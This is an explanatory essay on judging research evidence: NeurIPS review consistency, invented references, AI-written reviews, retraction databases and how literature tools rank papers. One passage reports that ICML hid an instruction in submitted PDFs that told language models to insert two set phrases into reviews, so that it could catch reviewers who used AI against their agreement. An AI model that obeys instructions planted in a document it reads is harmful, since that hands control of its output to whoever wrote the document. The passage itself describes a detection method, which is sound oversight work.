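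The largest difference is what it means when a preprint stays unpublished. In the example with 1,000 preprints, 10% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones never reached a journal. The likelihood ratio for staying unpublished is 10/80, or 0.125, which lowers the probability that a preprint is sound from 70% to 23%. Alignment researchers have less reason to seek a journal and fewer suitable ones. If refereed venues published only 40% of sound alignment preprints and 20% of flawed ones, the ratio would be 60/80, or 0.75, and the probability would fall only to 64%. These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for alignment research.

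Either way, the lack of a journal version becomes evidence of a flaw only with time. On the day a preprint is posted, sound and flawed papers are equally unpublished, so the ratio is 1. Bai's trials took a median of 186 days to reach a journal, while *The academic impact of Open Science* cites an average of 16.3 months for three areas of mathematics. An assistant should therefore not count the lack of a journal version against a preprint posted last month, and should check how long publication normally takes in the field before counting it against an older one.

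## What acceptance at a machine-learning conference shows

Most refereed AI research appears at conferences rather than in journals. The largest include NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. Several reviewers score each paper, an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection, and the programme chairs make the final decision. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers measured how much that decision depends on who reviews the paper.

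### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. The counts for 2014 come from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and those for 2021 from *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
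| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 49.4% | 50.6% |

In 2021 the two committees made 2 × 99 + 203 = 401 acceptances, and 203 of these were of papers that the other committee rejected. If NeurIPS had repeated its review with different people, about half the accepted papers would have changed. The 23% is lower because it is a share of all the papers, including the many that both committees rejected.

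The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. A committee that picked papers at random, at the 2021 experiment's average acceptance rate of 22.7%, would have rejected 77.3% of the papers that the other committee accepted.

NeurIPS was about five times as large in 2021 as in 2014, but the committees disagreed no more often, so growth alone had not made the review process more arbitrary. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* adds that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

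### How far one decision should move a reader

Bayes' rule turns the 2021 counts into a likelihood ratio. Take the claim that a second committee would accept a given paper. Before the reader knows of any decision, its probability is 22.7%, which is odds of 401 to 1,363, or 0.29. When the second committee accepted a paper, the first had accepted it in 198 of 401 cases. When the second rejected it, the first had accepted it in 203 of 1,363 cases. The ratio for an acceptance is therefore

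(198/401) / (203/1,363) = 0.494 / 0.149 = 3.3

and the ratio for a rejection is

(203/401) / (1,160/1,363) = 0.506 / 0.851 = 0.59

| What the reader knows | Odds that a second committee would accept | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No decision | 0.29 | 22.7% |
| One committee accepted | 0.98 | 49.4% |
| One committee rejected | 0.18 | 14.9% |

An acceptance more than triples the odds, while a rejection cuts them by only about 40%. A rejection is weak evidence because conferences reject most submissions, including many that another committee would have accepted.

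These ratios concern a second committee's verdict, not the paper's truth. As *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* warns, consistent decisions need not be correct, since two committees can share a blind spot. The second committee is also unreliable, so acceptance is probably stronger evidence of the qualities both committees look for than the ratio of 3.3 suggests. But those qualities include novelty and interest as well as soundness, and a false result can easily be novel and interesting. Nobody has established which of the 882 papers were right, so the ratio for truth is unknown.

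### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the first experiment, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* compared the reviewers' scores from 2014 with the number of citations each paper had since received. Among accepted papers the correlation was 0.051, which is almost zero. The follow-up also traced where rejected papers later appeared, and among these the correlation was 0.22, which is still weak and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations. The paper concludes that the 2014 process could identify poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones. It also attributes half of the variation in scores to the subjective opinions of individual reviewers.

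The contrast between accepted and rejected papers is partly statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations also measure attention, which a wrong but provocative paper can attract. Still, an assistant comparing two accepted papers has little reason to prefer the one with the higher score.

### What reviewers judge, and what they check

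In 2014 NeurIPS asked its reviewers to judge quality, clarity, originality and significance. The chairs of ICLR 2027, explaining their new submission rules, reduce the task to judging correctness (whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims) and significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). They describe correctness as mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance as entirely subjective.

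A committee can reject a correct paper because its result is not new enough. It can also accept a false one, because reviewers judge the evidence on the page and normally assume that the authors ran the experiments as described. Reviewers also don't have to check the details carefully. The 2021 NeurIPS review form let them call themselves fairly confident in their assessment while stating that the mathematics and other details were "not carefully checked".

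Probably few reviewers run a paper's code. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload code to help reviewers but does not require it. It also accepts code that reviewers cannot run, for example because the code needs special hardware. No conference seems to publish figures on how many reviewers try to run the code.

The best-known tests with planted errors come from medicine. Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, three papers with nine major errors in each. On average, the reviewers found no more than about three per paper. There seems to be no comparable test at a machine-learning conference, but the 2021 experiment also suggests that reviewers miss errors, since in some papers one committee found a flaw that the other missed.

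### More papers and newer reviewers

The conferences have grown much larger since the second experiment. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020. In 2025 it received 21,575 and accepted 5,290 (24.5%), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

AAAI-26, held in Singapore in January 2026, was larger still. AAAI (2026) reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track, roughly 23,000 of which remained after a check against its submission rules. In *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, Jenkins and Taylor (2026) mention nearly 26,000 papers, each with at least two human reviews. They do not explain the difference, but may have counted other tracks.

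Acceptance rates also depend on which submissions are counted. The chairs of ICLR 2026 report accepting 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, or 27.4%. But authors withdrew 5,042 submissions, many presumably after seeing poor reviews, and the chairs rejected 779 without a full review. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision.

To cope with the number of submissions, AAAI nearly tripled its programme committee in a year, to more than 28,000 people. Many of them must have been new to reviewing, and the ICLR 2027 chairs warn that beginners may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the conference's list of reviewers. Those that went to full review did about half as well as papers with an author on the committee. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions, only one of which may have no author qualified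 to review.

### References to papers that do not exist

Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so invented references give some idea of how closely reviewers read. In late 2025 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found 50 invented references in papers under review for ICLR 2026. It then scanned 4,841 of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its software flagged references that it could not find in databases or by web search, and its staff then checked each one. The original report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues), lists 100 invented references and gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analysed the full list, counts 53, about 1% of the papers scanned.

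Reviewers should have noticed some of these citations. One accepted paper credits an article to John Doe and Jane Smith, and another cites an author called Firstname Lastname.

The 53 papers are a minimum, because GPTZero says it found hundreds of invented references and published only 100. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built their own checker for *Phantom References* and estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers contains at least two likely invented references. That would be roughly 260 of the 5,290 accepted papers. They counted works that do not exist and references with largely wrong authors, but ignored ordinary slips such as a wrong year. They found likely cases even in award-winning papers.

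Other counts cover different years and venues:

- *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid or fabricated references in 604 of 56,381 papers from leading AI and security venues, or 1.07%. The sample goes back to 2020, and the problem grew by 80.9% in 2025 alone.
- *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where such references had been very rare until 2024.

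It is harder to say what an invented reference implies about a paper's result. In the NeurIPS board's view, it does not necessarily invalidate the rest of the paper. In *machine learning research is not serious research*, a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) asks whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

For a reader's purposes, the board is largely right about single cases. In *GhostCite*'s survey, 41.5% of 94 researchers said they copy reference entries without checking them. If this carelessness is so common, one bad entry should only slightly lower the odds that a paper is sound, and it doesn't weaken an experiment that others can rerun from public code. It matters more if the argument relies on the missing work, or if the data are private and readers have to trust that the authors were careful. Several invented references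 in one bibliography are a much worse sign, and Russinovich and colleagues found some papers with five or more.

Before accepting papers for 2026, ICLR's organisers ran software over the reference lists, had area chairs look at whatever it flagged, and then checked every flagged reference themselves. The software often raised false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English. ICLR rejected every paper with a reference confirmed to be invented and let authors appeal. Acceptance at ICLR 2026 is therefore better evidence that a paper's references exist than acceptance at NeurIPS 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero says ICLR has also hired it to check future submissions. An assistant can also check a paper's references itself, which cost Russinovich and colleagues about four cents a paper.

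### Reviews written by AI

Pangram, another company that sells a detector, produced the most quoted estimate of AI-written reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews for the conference. As a control, Pangram ran the same detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it classified none as fully AI-generated.

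The control is good evidence that the detector rarely flags text that people wrote themselves. But the detector cannot distinguish a reviewer who read the paper, formed a view and had a model write it up from one who left the whole task to the model. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, which leads Emi to suspect that many reviewers left the whole task to the model. That is plausible, but lenient reviewers may also be more likely to use AI.

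ICLR did not publish a percentage of its own. In November 2025, it warned reviewers that it might reject their own papers if their reviews contained false claims or invented references. The organisers later ran two detectors on all reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. They treated a flag as a possible sign of poor quality rather than an offence, and said they would remove reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews.

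For its 2026 conference, ICML imposed a complete ban on AI use only on reviewers who had agreed to work without it. To detect violations, the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF for language models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

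ICML's 1% is consistent with Pangram's 21%, because ICML counted only people who had agreed to the ban and caught only those careless enough to give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the form. Neither number measures how good the reviews were or whether a model can review a paper well.

People also use AI to write position papers. For its 2026 position paper track, NeurIPS used Pangram's detector and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for breaking its rules on AI-written text. For another 123, it asked the authors to show that people had done substantial work. Under its 2025 rule, arXiv's computer science section relies on tracks like this one to screen position papers.

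### Reviews as evidence

ICLR's chairs defend conference review on several grounds. Nobody can read everything, so someone has to pick out the findings that deserve wide attention. Expecting review encourages authors to make their work more robust before submitting it, and the reviews help them fix remaining problems. People outside the field, who cannot judge the research themselves, also need some indication of which results are credible.

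The experiments give the first argument some support. In 2021, the second committee rejected 85% of the papers that the first had rejected, but it rejected 77% of all papers, so the filter works only moderately well. Someone choosing among thousands of unread papers should still start with the accepted ones, since each is about three times as likely as a rejected paper to pass a second review. The benefit to authors is harder to measure, because comparing drafts does not reveal improvements they made before submitting.

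Another advantage of conference review for an AI research assistant is that it often leaves a public record. Many conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview. ICLR publishes the papers, reviews and discussions there, and after the decisions it adds the authors' names, even for rejected papers. This allowed Pangram to examine every review. The ACL conferences disclose much less, and *HalluCitation Matters* calls for them to publish their reviews and rejected papers.

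An assistant that can read the review record can rely on the reasons for a decision rather than the decision alone. Suppose that ICLR rejected two papers. Reviewers of the first found the method too similar to earlier work, which is no reason to doubt the result. Reviewers of the second noticed that the test questions also appeared in the training data. The result would still be doubtful if another conference later accepted the paper, unless the authors had repeated the experiment with clean data. An accepted paper can also have a serious unresolved objection, as the emergent misalignment paper did at Nature.

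An assistant should treat reviewers' scores more cautiously than their written reasons, especially for ICLR 2026. During the discussion period, someone exploited a fault in OpenReview to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers restored every score to what it was before the authors replied, froze the discussions and assigned new area chairs. A low score from that year may therefore reflect a problem that the authors had already fixed, so an assistant should look for the fix in the final paper.

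A review may come from a model or a beginner. If it points to a specific fault, the assistant can look for that fault in the paper, regardless of who wrote the review. The assistant can't check general praise this way. A user learns little about a result from "peer-reviewed at ICLR." It would be more useful to write, "ICLR accepted this paper, but one reviewer objected that it tested only one small model, and the final version still reports no others."

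## Retracted journal articles in AI answers

Referees review a paper before anyone has tried to build on it, so some faults come to light only after publication. The journal may then retract the article, but the article keeps its title, its DOI and the journal's name. Retracted articles are therefore a good test of whether an AI research assistant checks an article's current status and then leaves it out or mentions the retraction. An assistant that relies on the journal's name will keep citing the article.

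### Nine free tools and 15 retracted articles

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, published in May 2026, tested the free versions of nine AI tools. They chose the ten most cited retracted articles and five that journals had retracted shortly before May 2025. All but two were medical. For each article, they gave every tool five tasks:

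1. Give an overview of publications on the article's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the same topic.
3. Summarise the article, given its title and authors.
4. Say whether it has been retracted.
5. Explain why.

In each of the first three tasks, a tool failed if it used the article without mentioning the retraction, even if it called the article "controversial." The team ran the tests between June and September 2025 and asked every question twice.

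| Tool | All five tasks correct | Article used in tasks 1–2 without a warning | Ratings that changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |

The bottom three tools are the ones sold specifically for research. A single mistake in five tasks was enough to fail an article, so their zeros don't mean that every answer was wrong. The figures for tasks 1 and 2 are also hard to interpret, because a tool passed if it left the article out, whether it had recognised the retraction or not found the article. Copilot's low error rate could have either cause.

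In a smaller test for MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), journalists asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. In June 2025, Consensus used 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only five of the same papers. Other updates may have helped, but such a large drop in two months suggests that the tool's main problem had been missing retraction data.

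All these results are more than a year old, and there seem to be no published tests of the models of late 2026.

### What models remember without a search

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested GPT-4o-mini without a web search in September 2024. They used 217 widely discussed articles, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or seriously questioned. They gave the model each article's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to grade the article's quality from one to four stars, the scale used in Britain's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 articles averaged about 2.5 stars or more.

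The team had also mistakenly submitted two retraction notices instead of the abstracts. These scored 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the minimum, so the model could evidently take a retraction into account when the prompt contained it.

Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It called the claim true in 44% of its answers, and true, partly true or supported by research in about two-thirds. For example, it endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah that was based on a forged fossil, although the journal had retracted the article in 2012. But it consistently cast doubt on three claims about COVID-19. A claim from a retracted article can still be true, so not all the positive answers were errors.

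None of these prompts asked about retraction directly. In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models, without search, whether articles had been retracted. All 161 articles had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B wrongly described 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. The models often explained that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they had checked only the prompt.

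Even when a model recognised a retraction, its explanation was often wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a well-known paper on superconductivity partly to fabricated data. In its notice, the journal questions where the materials came from, how the data were processed and whether some measurements were reliable, but the passage Thelwall quotes contains no allegation of fabrication. An assistant that repeated Gemma's explanation would make a serious accusation without a source.

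Thelwall also tested the models on articles that no journal had retracted. Given titles and abstracts, the three models together answered "retracted" in 73 of 483 cases for retracted articles and in 28 of 48,831 for the others. The likelihood ratio for that answer is

(73/483) / (28/48,831) = 0.151 / 0.00057 ≈ 260

For "not retracted" the ratio is 0.85. On these figures, an answer of "retracted" from a model's memory is strong evidence of a retraction, but an answer of "not retracted" is almost no evidence either way.

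The ratio of 260, however, comes from an easy comparison between famous retracted articles and ordinary articles from eight journals. Konradin Metze and colleagues ran a harder test, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions on the site's list. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of the sound ones, which puts the ratio below 3 (50% divided by 18% is 2.8). The false-alarm rate for other authors' papers was about 4.5%, so the chatbots seem to have flagged some of Boldt's papers because of his reputation.

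When Metze's team repeated the test three months later, some chatbots described papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such answers useless in practice, though they would help if the assistant then checked the papers itself.

### Where the warning gets lost

A language model learns from articles collected at a particular time. A retraction notice usually appears later, as a separate document, so the collection can contain the article without the notice.

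In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models. About 12,229 of them, or a third, were in it. The collection contained no mention of the retraction for 115 (79%) of the 145 papers in a checked sample. A model trained only on peS2o could not have learned about those retractions.

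The estimate seems sound, with some reservations. Gracia's first check of the matching method failed, but a larger one found that 145 of 150 matches were correct. A single AI model did nearly all the reading, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. Gracia discloses all of this and states that the study does not show where models' wrong answers come from.

Missing retraction notices can't be the whole explanation, because Thelwall chose articles with a lot of press and social media coverage and the models still failed to recognise most of the retractions. Thelwall suggests that a model may have learned about a retraction but be unable to connect it with the article's title and abstract.

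Another experiment by Gracia, using official corrections to EU laws rather than retractions, shows how much a label in the prompt can help. Five models saw the original and corrected versions of a passage and had to choose the one that applies. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a label as original or correction, they were right 93% of the time, and the four larger models scored 99–100%. The labels made the task very easy, but they provided exactly the information the models had lacked.

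An assistant with web search can find out that a paper has been retracted, but it may still not tell the user. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) used 93 retracted papers on stem cells to test three chatbots, asking which study had reached a particular conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 47 of them. Grok 3 based 69 on them and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 answers.

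The librarian Aaron Tay traced several such failures by hand. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, compared a famous retracted paper with one that a journal had retracted quietly:

- Ai2 ScholarQA mentioned the famous retraction but missed the quiet one. Tay suspects that it had picked up the famous one from other papers' criticism.
- Undermind missed the famous retraction but reported the quiet one, because its copy of that title included the word "RETRACTED".
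- The assistant of the search service scite summarised the famous paper without a warning, although scite's own search page marked it as retracted.
- The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web at length, found both retractions.

Results were worse for uploaded files. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised a PDF without warning that the paper had been retracted, even when "RETRACTED" was stamped across the page. Tay found that users had to ask explicitly about its retraction status.

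### Looking up an article's standing

For an article with a DOI, an assistant does not need to rely on memory. Crossref, which registers DOIs for most scholarly journals, bought the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it free to use. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* put the number of retractions in it at more than 68,000 in November 2026. A lookup takes four steps:

1. Find the DOI on the article's web page or in the PDF. If there is none, search for the exact title.
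2. Request the record for that DOI from Crossref's public interface. As Crossref's *Retraction Watch data in Labs* explains, a field called "updated-by" shows whether and when the article was retracted. The notice has a matching field, "update-to", which points back to the article and, Crossref adds, names the publisher or Retraction Watch as the source.
3. Look up the article in the Retraction Watch file, which its curators update every working day. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation lists the columns, including the reasons and the type of notice: retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement.
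4. Read the notice itself.

OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, is quicker to check because a single field shows whether a work has been retracted. Gracia found that OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397 randomly sampled retracted papers. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a self-published comparison of retraction databases, found only 22 unflagged papers among 20,779.

OpenAlex more often errs by marking works as retracted when they are not. Tesseract Academy found that it also marks about 95% of retraction notices as retracted, so an assistant that filters out flagged works would exclude the notices that explain the retractions. An earlier error affected about 2,300 works that had received only corrections or expressions of concern. Portenoy (2024) announced the fix in *Retractions data update*. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2025), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in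 OpenAlex*, blame the single yes-or-no field, which cannot distinguish a retraction from a milder notice.

No database of retractions is complete. Tesseract Academy counted 137,243 DOIs that at least one of four databases lists as retracted, and only 19% of them appear in all four. Part of the disagreement arises because OpenAlex includes notices and Europe PMC mainly covers the life sciences. But even the two datasets Crossref distributes, its publishers' reports and the Retraction Watch file, agree on only 72% of the articles that either lists. One publisher's record misspells the notice type as "retration", so a program that looks for the correct spelling will miss it, although the paper's title begins with "RETRACTED". An assistant should therefore check at least two databases and read the paper's title.

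An assistant can also look up an article before it is retracted. Cureus took 16 months to retract the article that cited bixonimania, and a lookup before then would have shown no problem. Retracted claims also spread through articles that are in good standing. In Gracia's study, 212 of the 397 retracted papers were cited by works published at least a year after the retraction. An assistant should therefore also check the standing of the papers an article cites.

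An assistant that finds a retraction still has to read the reason for it. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to peS2o, the notices cite errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, plagiarism in 11%, duplicate publication in 10%, and falsified or fabricated data in 7%. A duplicate publication may report a sound result, which the assistant can cite from the original. One of the 15 articles in Labenbacher's test, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, was retracted in 2018 because of errors in how some participants were assigned to groups. The New England Journal of Medicine published a corrected analysis at the same time, which an assistant can cite instead.

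Leaving out every retracted article would also make some questions impossible to answer, such as how a false claim about vaccines spread. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes a score that penalises AI systems only when they cite retracted work as support without a warning.

### Corrections to preprints and forum posts

Retraction databases cover little AI safety research, because so much of it never appears in a journal. For a forum post, finding no entry has a likelihood ratio of 1, since a false post would have no entry either. An assistant has to look for corrections on the site itself, where some are easier to read than others:

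| Venue | What an assistant can read | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Database records, the notice | The notice, when it has only a PDF or a copy from another site |
| Preprint server | The list of versions, withdrawal notices, the authors' comments | What changed between versions; other people's concerns |
| Forum | Edits that the author has marked; the first comments | Unmarked edits; objections deep in a thread |
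| Company site | The current page | What the page used to say |

The entries in the last column follow from how these sites and tools work. No study seems to have measured how often assistants miss corrections to preprints or forum posts.

On arXiv, every version of a paper has its own address. When authors withdraw a paper, arXiv adds a new version with a notice, but a link to version 1 still opens a normal-looking PDF. An assistant should therefore open the paper's main page, which lists all the versions. Authors don't have to explain what they changed between versions, so the assistant may have to compare the texts.

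When a journal retracts an article, the preprint doesn't automatically change, and MIT Technology Review notes that such copies are scattered around the web. Looking up an arXiv paper's own DOI in Crossref won't show the retraction, because arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite instead. The assistant has to find out whether a journal published the paper and, if so, look up the journal article's DOI.

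One advantage of forum posts and personal websites over journals is that the author can put a correction right beside the claim. titotal did this after wrongly accusing the AI 2027 forecasters of leaving out their estimates. Tesseract Academy similarly uses its page to withdraw one of its earlier counts and explain how the mistake happened. Anyone who opens either page now will see the correction, but a model that learned the original text in training may still repeat the error. An assistant should rely on the current page when it differs from what the model learned.

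This only works if the author admits the mistake. Otherwise the correction may exist only in the comments. Company pages usually have no public comments or list of versions. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps dated copies of many web pages, so an assistant can sometimes compare a company's current claim with the one on the page at launch.

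## Ratings that score a paper by its venue and its citations

Checking whether an article has been corrected or retracted takes several steps, and an assistant has to repeat them for every source. Rating sources by venue is much quicker, because one judgement about Nature can cover every article it publishes. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI safety written largely by AI models, rates its sources this way.

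### One effect, two ratings

The wiki rates Nature 5 out of 5. Anthropic's and OpenAI's company sites get 4; arXiv, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum get 3; and Substack, which hosts newsletters and personal blogs, gets 2. The wiki's entry for the Nature article on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues therefore shows a 5, with a note that the rating comes from the venue. Papers on arXiv about the same effect get 3.

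The entry also lists the article's methodology as "peer-reviewed", which doesn't describe how the team ran the experiment. Its summary repeats the abstract's 50% figure but omits that it comes from the model GPT-4.1. A reader who sees the top rating beside it has little reason to check.

The same text can also get different ratings depending on which site the link goes to. titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model would get a 2 on Substack and a 3 on LessWrong. OpenAI's replication of emergent misalignment would get a 3 as an arXiv preprint and a 4 as a page on OpenAI's site.

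The wiki's creator called it experimental and warned that any grade without a citation might be a guess by the AI model Claude, so its ratings shouldn't be treated as the field's judgement. The site has not been actively maintained since May 2026, but its pages are still easy to find, and an assistant that reads one could mistake the 5 for a judgement of the article itself. The wiki at least shows where the rating comes from, whereas other tools use similar signals in ways that are harder to see.

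### What literature tools feed into their rankings

PaperQA2 is an open-source program that answers questions from scientific papers. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, and Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2* documents the current version. Elicit and Keenious, two search services for academic papers, publish explanations of how they rank papers. *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, by the librarian Aaron Tay, explains in detail how Consensus, a similar service, ranks them.

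| Tool | What affects the ranking | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | A model's judgement of relevance, made with the citation count and journal in view | An answer with citations to pages |
| Consensus | Relevance, citations, recency, journal reputation | Labels for citations, journal and study design; a tally of "yes" and "no" papers |
| Elicit | Mainly similarity in meaning; citations and recency according to one of its pages | Papers in a table, with an optional filter for journal rank |
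| Keenious | Relevance first, then citations, recency, peer-review status, type of venue and language | A ranked list grouped by research area |

PaperQA2 first collects papers with a keyword search and cuts them into passages. A language model then summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance to the question, and a model writes the answer from the best summaries. The prompt for each summary includes the paper's citation count and an estimate of the journal's quality (Rodriques and Skarlinski, 2025, *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark*). The model receives both as text instead of combining them in a formula, so it is hard to predict how much they change the relevance score.

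PaperQA2's good test results don't settle whether rating papers by venue and citations helps. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. But the questions tested whether the program could find what a paper reports, so repeating a false finding would have scored as well as repeating a true one. Accuracy fell when the team removed the summarising step, but because they removed the whole step, the result doesn't show what the citation counts contributed.

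PaperQA2 also uses citations to find papers, which is easier to defend. It starts from a relevant paper and follows citations to the works it cites and the works that cite it. This significantly increased how often the program found the right paper. For this purpose, a citation only has to link papers on related topics, so it works equally well when the later paper criticizes the earlier one.

Keenious explains its ranking unusually clearly. It ranks papers by relevance first and uses other signals only to reorder papers that match the query about equally well. It boosts papers from journals and other outlets listed in a Norwegian index of scientific publications, with a larger boost for those in the index's upper level. A preprint will therefore tend to rank below an equally relevant paper from a listed outlet. Keenious says it doesn't penalize unlisted venues, but only the order matters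 in a ranking, so raising every listed paper by one point has the same effect as lowering every unlisted paper by one.

Elicit's *AI search for researchers* lists citation count and recency among the features the tool uses to find relevant papers, but Elicit's guidance on how to cite the tool describes a ranking by topical relevance and mentions neither. The pages may describe different versions, but a user who reads both can't tell whether citations affected the results.

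Elicit's filter is a larger risk for someone studying AI safety. For systematic reviews, Elicit offers a slider based on the SCImago Journal Rank, a measure of how often other journals cite a journal. The default setting includes papers from unranked journals. The next setting admits "all ranked journals", which presumably removes every preprint. Consensus has a button that explicitly excludes preprints. A user who uses either filter to improve the results would lose a large part of the alignment literature, and the answer would not show what was missing.

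### Labels and tallies

Consensus reranks its 1,500 best matches by relevance and by what it treats as the strength of the research. It labels some papers "Highly Cited" and, according to the University of Virginia Library, explains that such a paper's results are not necessarily more valid. This is a good warning, but the ranking has already used the citation count by the time the user reads the warning.

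Another label, "Rigorous Journal", marks papers from journals in the top half of an index by SciScore. SciScore's software checks whether papers report details such as randomisation, blinding, sample-size calculations and the identity of biological materials. These checks make sense in biomedicine and, unlike prestige, concern the methods. Tay's main objection is that a journal's good average is weak evidence about any one of its papers. The index also fits other fields badly. A team that fine-tunes a language model has no cell line to authenticate, and SciScore isn't designed to check whether the test questions also appeared in the training data.

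The Consensus Meter sorts papers by their answer to a yes-or-no question. In *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*, Tay asked whether chess lessons improve children's academic performance. Of 17 studies, seven said yes, two said possibly, four gave mixed results and four said no. The tally leaned towards yes, but none of the seven was a randomised trial, a systematic review or a meta-analysis. Studies of those kinds were among the more negative, so the best evidence leaned towards no. Tay could see this only because Consensus also shows the study designs.

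Counting votes ignores the size of a study and the size of its effect. It also hides differences between the questions that papers address. Whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned has a different answer for GPT-4o than for most of the open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, so no percentage of "yes" papers could answer that question.

The search service scite tries to make citations more informative by classifying each one as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work. This separates failed replications from successful ones. But most citations are mere mentions, so many papers have few that are classified as supporting or contrasting.

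### Do much-cited findings replicate?

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations to studies that three projects had tried to replicate: 100 in psychology, 18 in economics, and 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, which some news reports misstated as "153 times more". The gap did not close after the failed replications came out, and only 12% of the later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

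They suggest that referees accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. That would explain the pattern, but the pattern itself is uncertain because the sample is small and a few famous papers can dominate an average. If nine papers have 100 citations each and a tenth has 2,000, the mean is 290, almost three times the typical paper's count. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

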